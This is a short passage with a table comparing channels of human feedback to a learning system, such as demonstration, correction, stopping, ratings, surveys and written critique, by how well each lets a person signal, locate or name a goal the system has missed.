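A person can reveal a missing goal only if they have noticed that something is wrong. The table assumes that they have, and that the system checks how well its hypotheses fit instead of just picking the best one. "Locating" the gap means showing when or where in the behaviour it matters, and "naming" it means identifying the aspect the system has left out.

| Channel | Can it signal that something is missing? | Can it locate the gap? | Can it name it? |
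|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes, if no hypothesis explains the path | Partly, because it shows the whole path without marking what matters | No |
| Correction | Yes, if the push is a wasteful way to change every known feature | Yes, by its moment and direction | No |
| Stop | Weakly, if stops come when no hypothesis predicts them | Roughly, in time | No |
| Comparison | Weakly, if a pattern appears over many answers | Only if the two results differ in one respect | No |
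| Rating | Weakly, if ratings differ between results that the system scores alike | No | No |
| Clicks and watch time | Rarely, because some known motive usually fits | Only down to the item | No |
| Satisfaction survey | Yes, if the answers contradict what behaviour predicts | Only down to the item or session | Only if the question already names it |
| Written critique or request | Yes | Yes, if the person says when or where | Yes, if the system can connect the words to something it senses |
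| Feature trace | No, since the robot asks for it after another signal has revealed a gap | Yes, by covering positions where the feature is strong and weak | In effect, by isolating the feature without a word for it |
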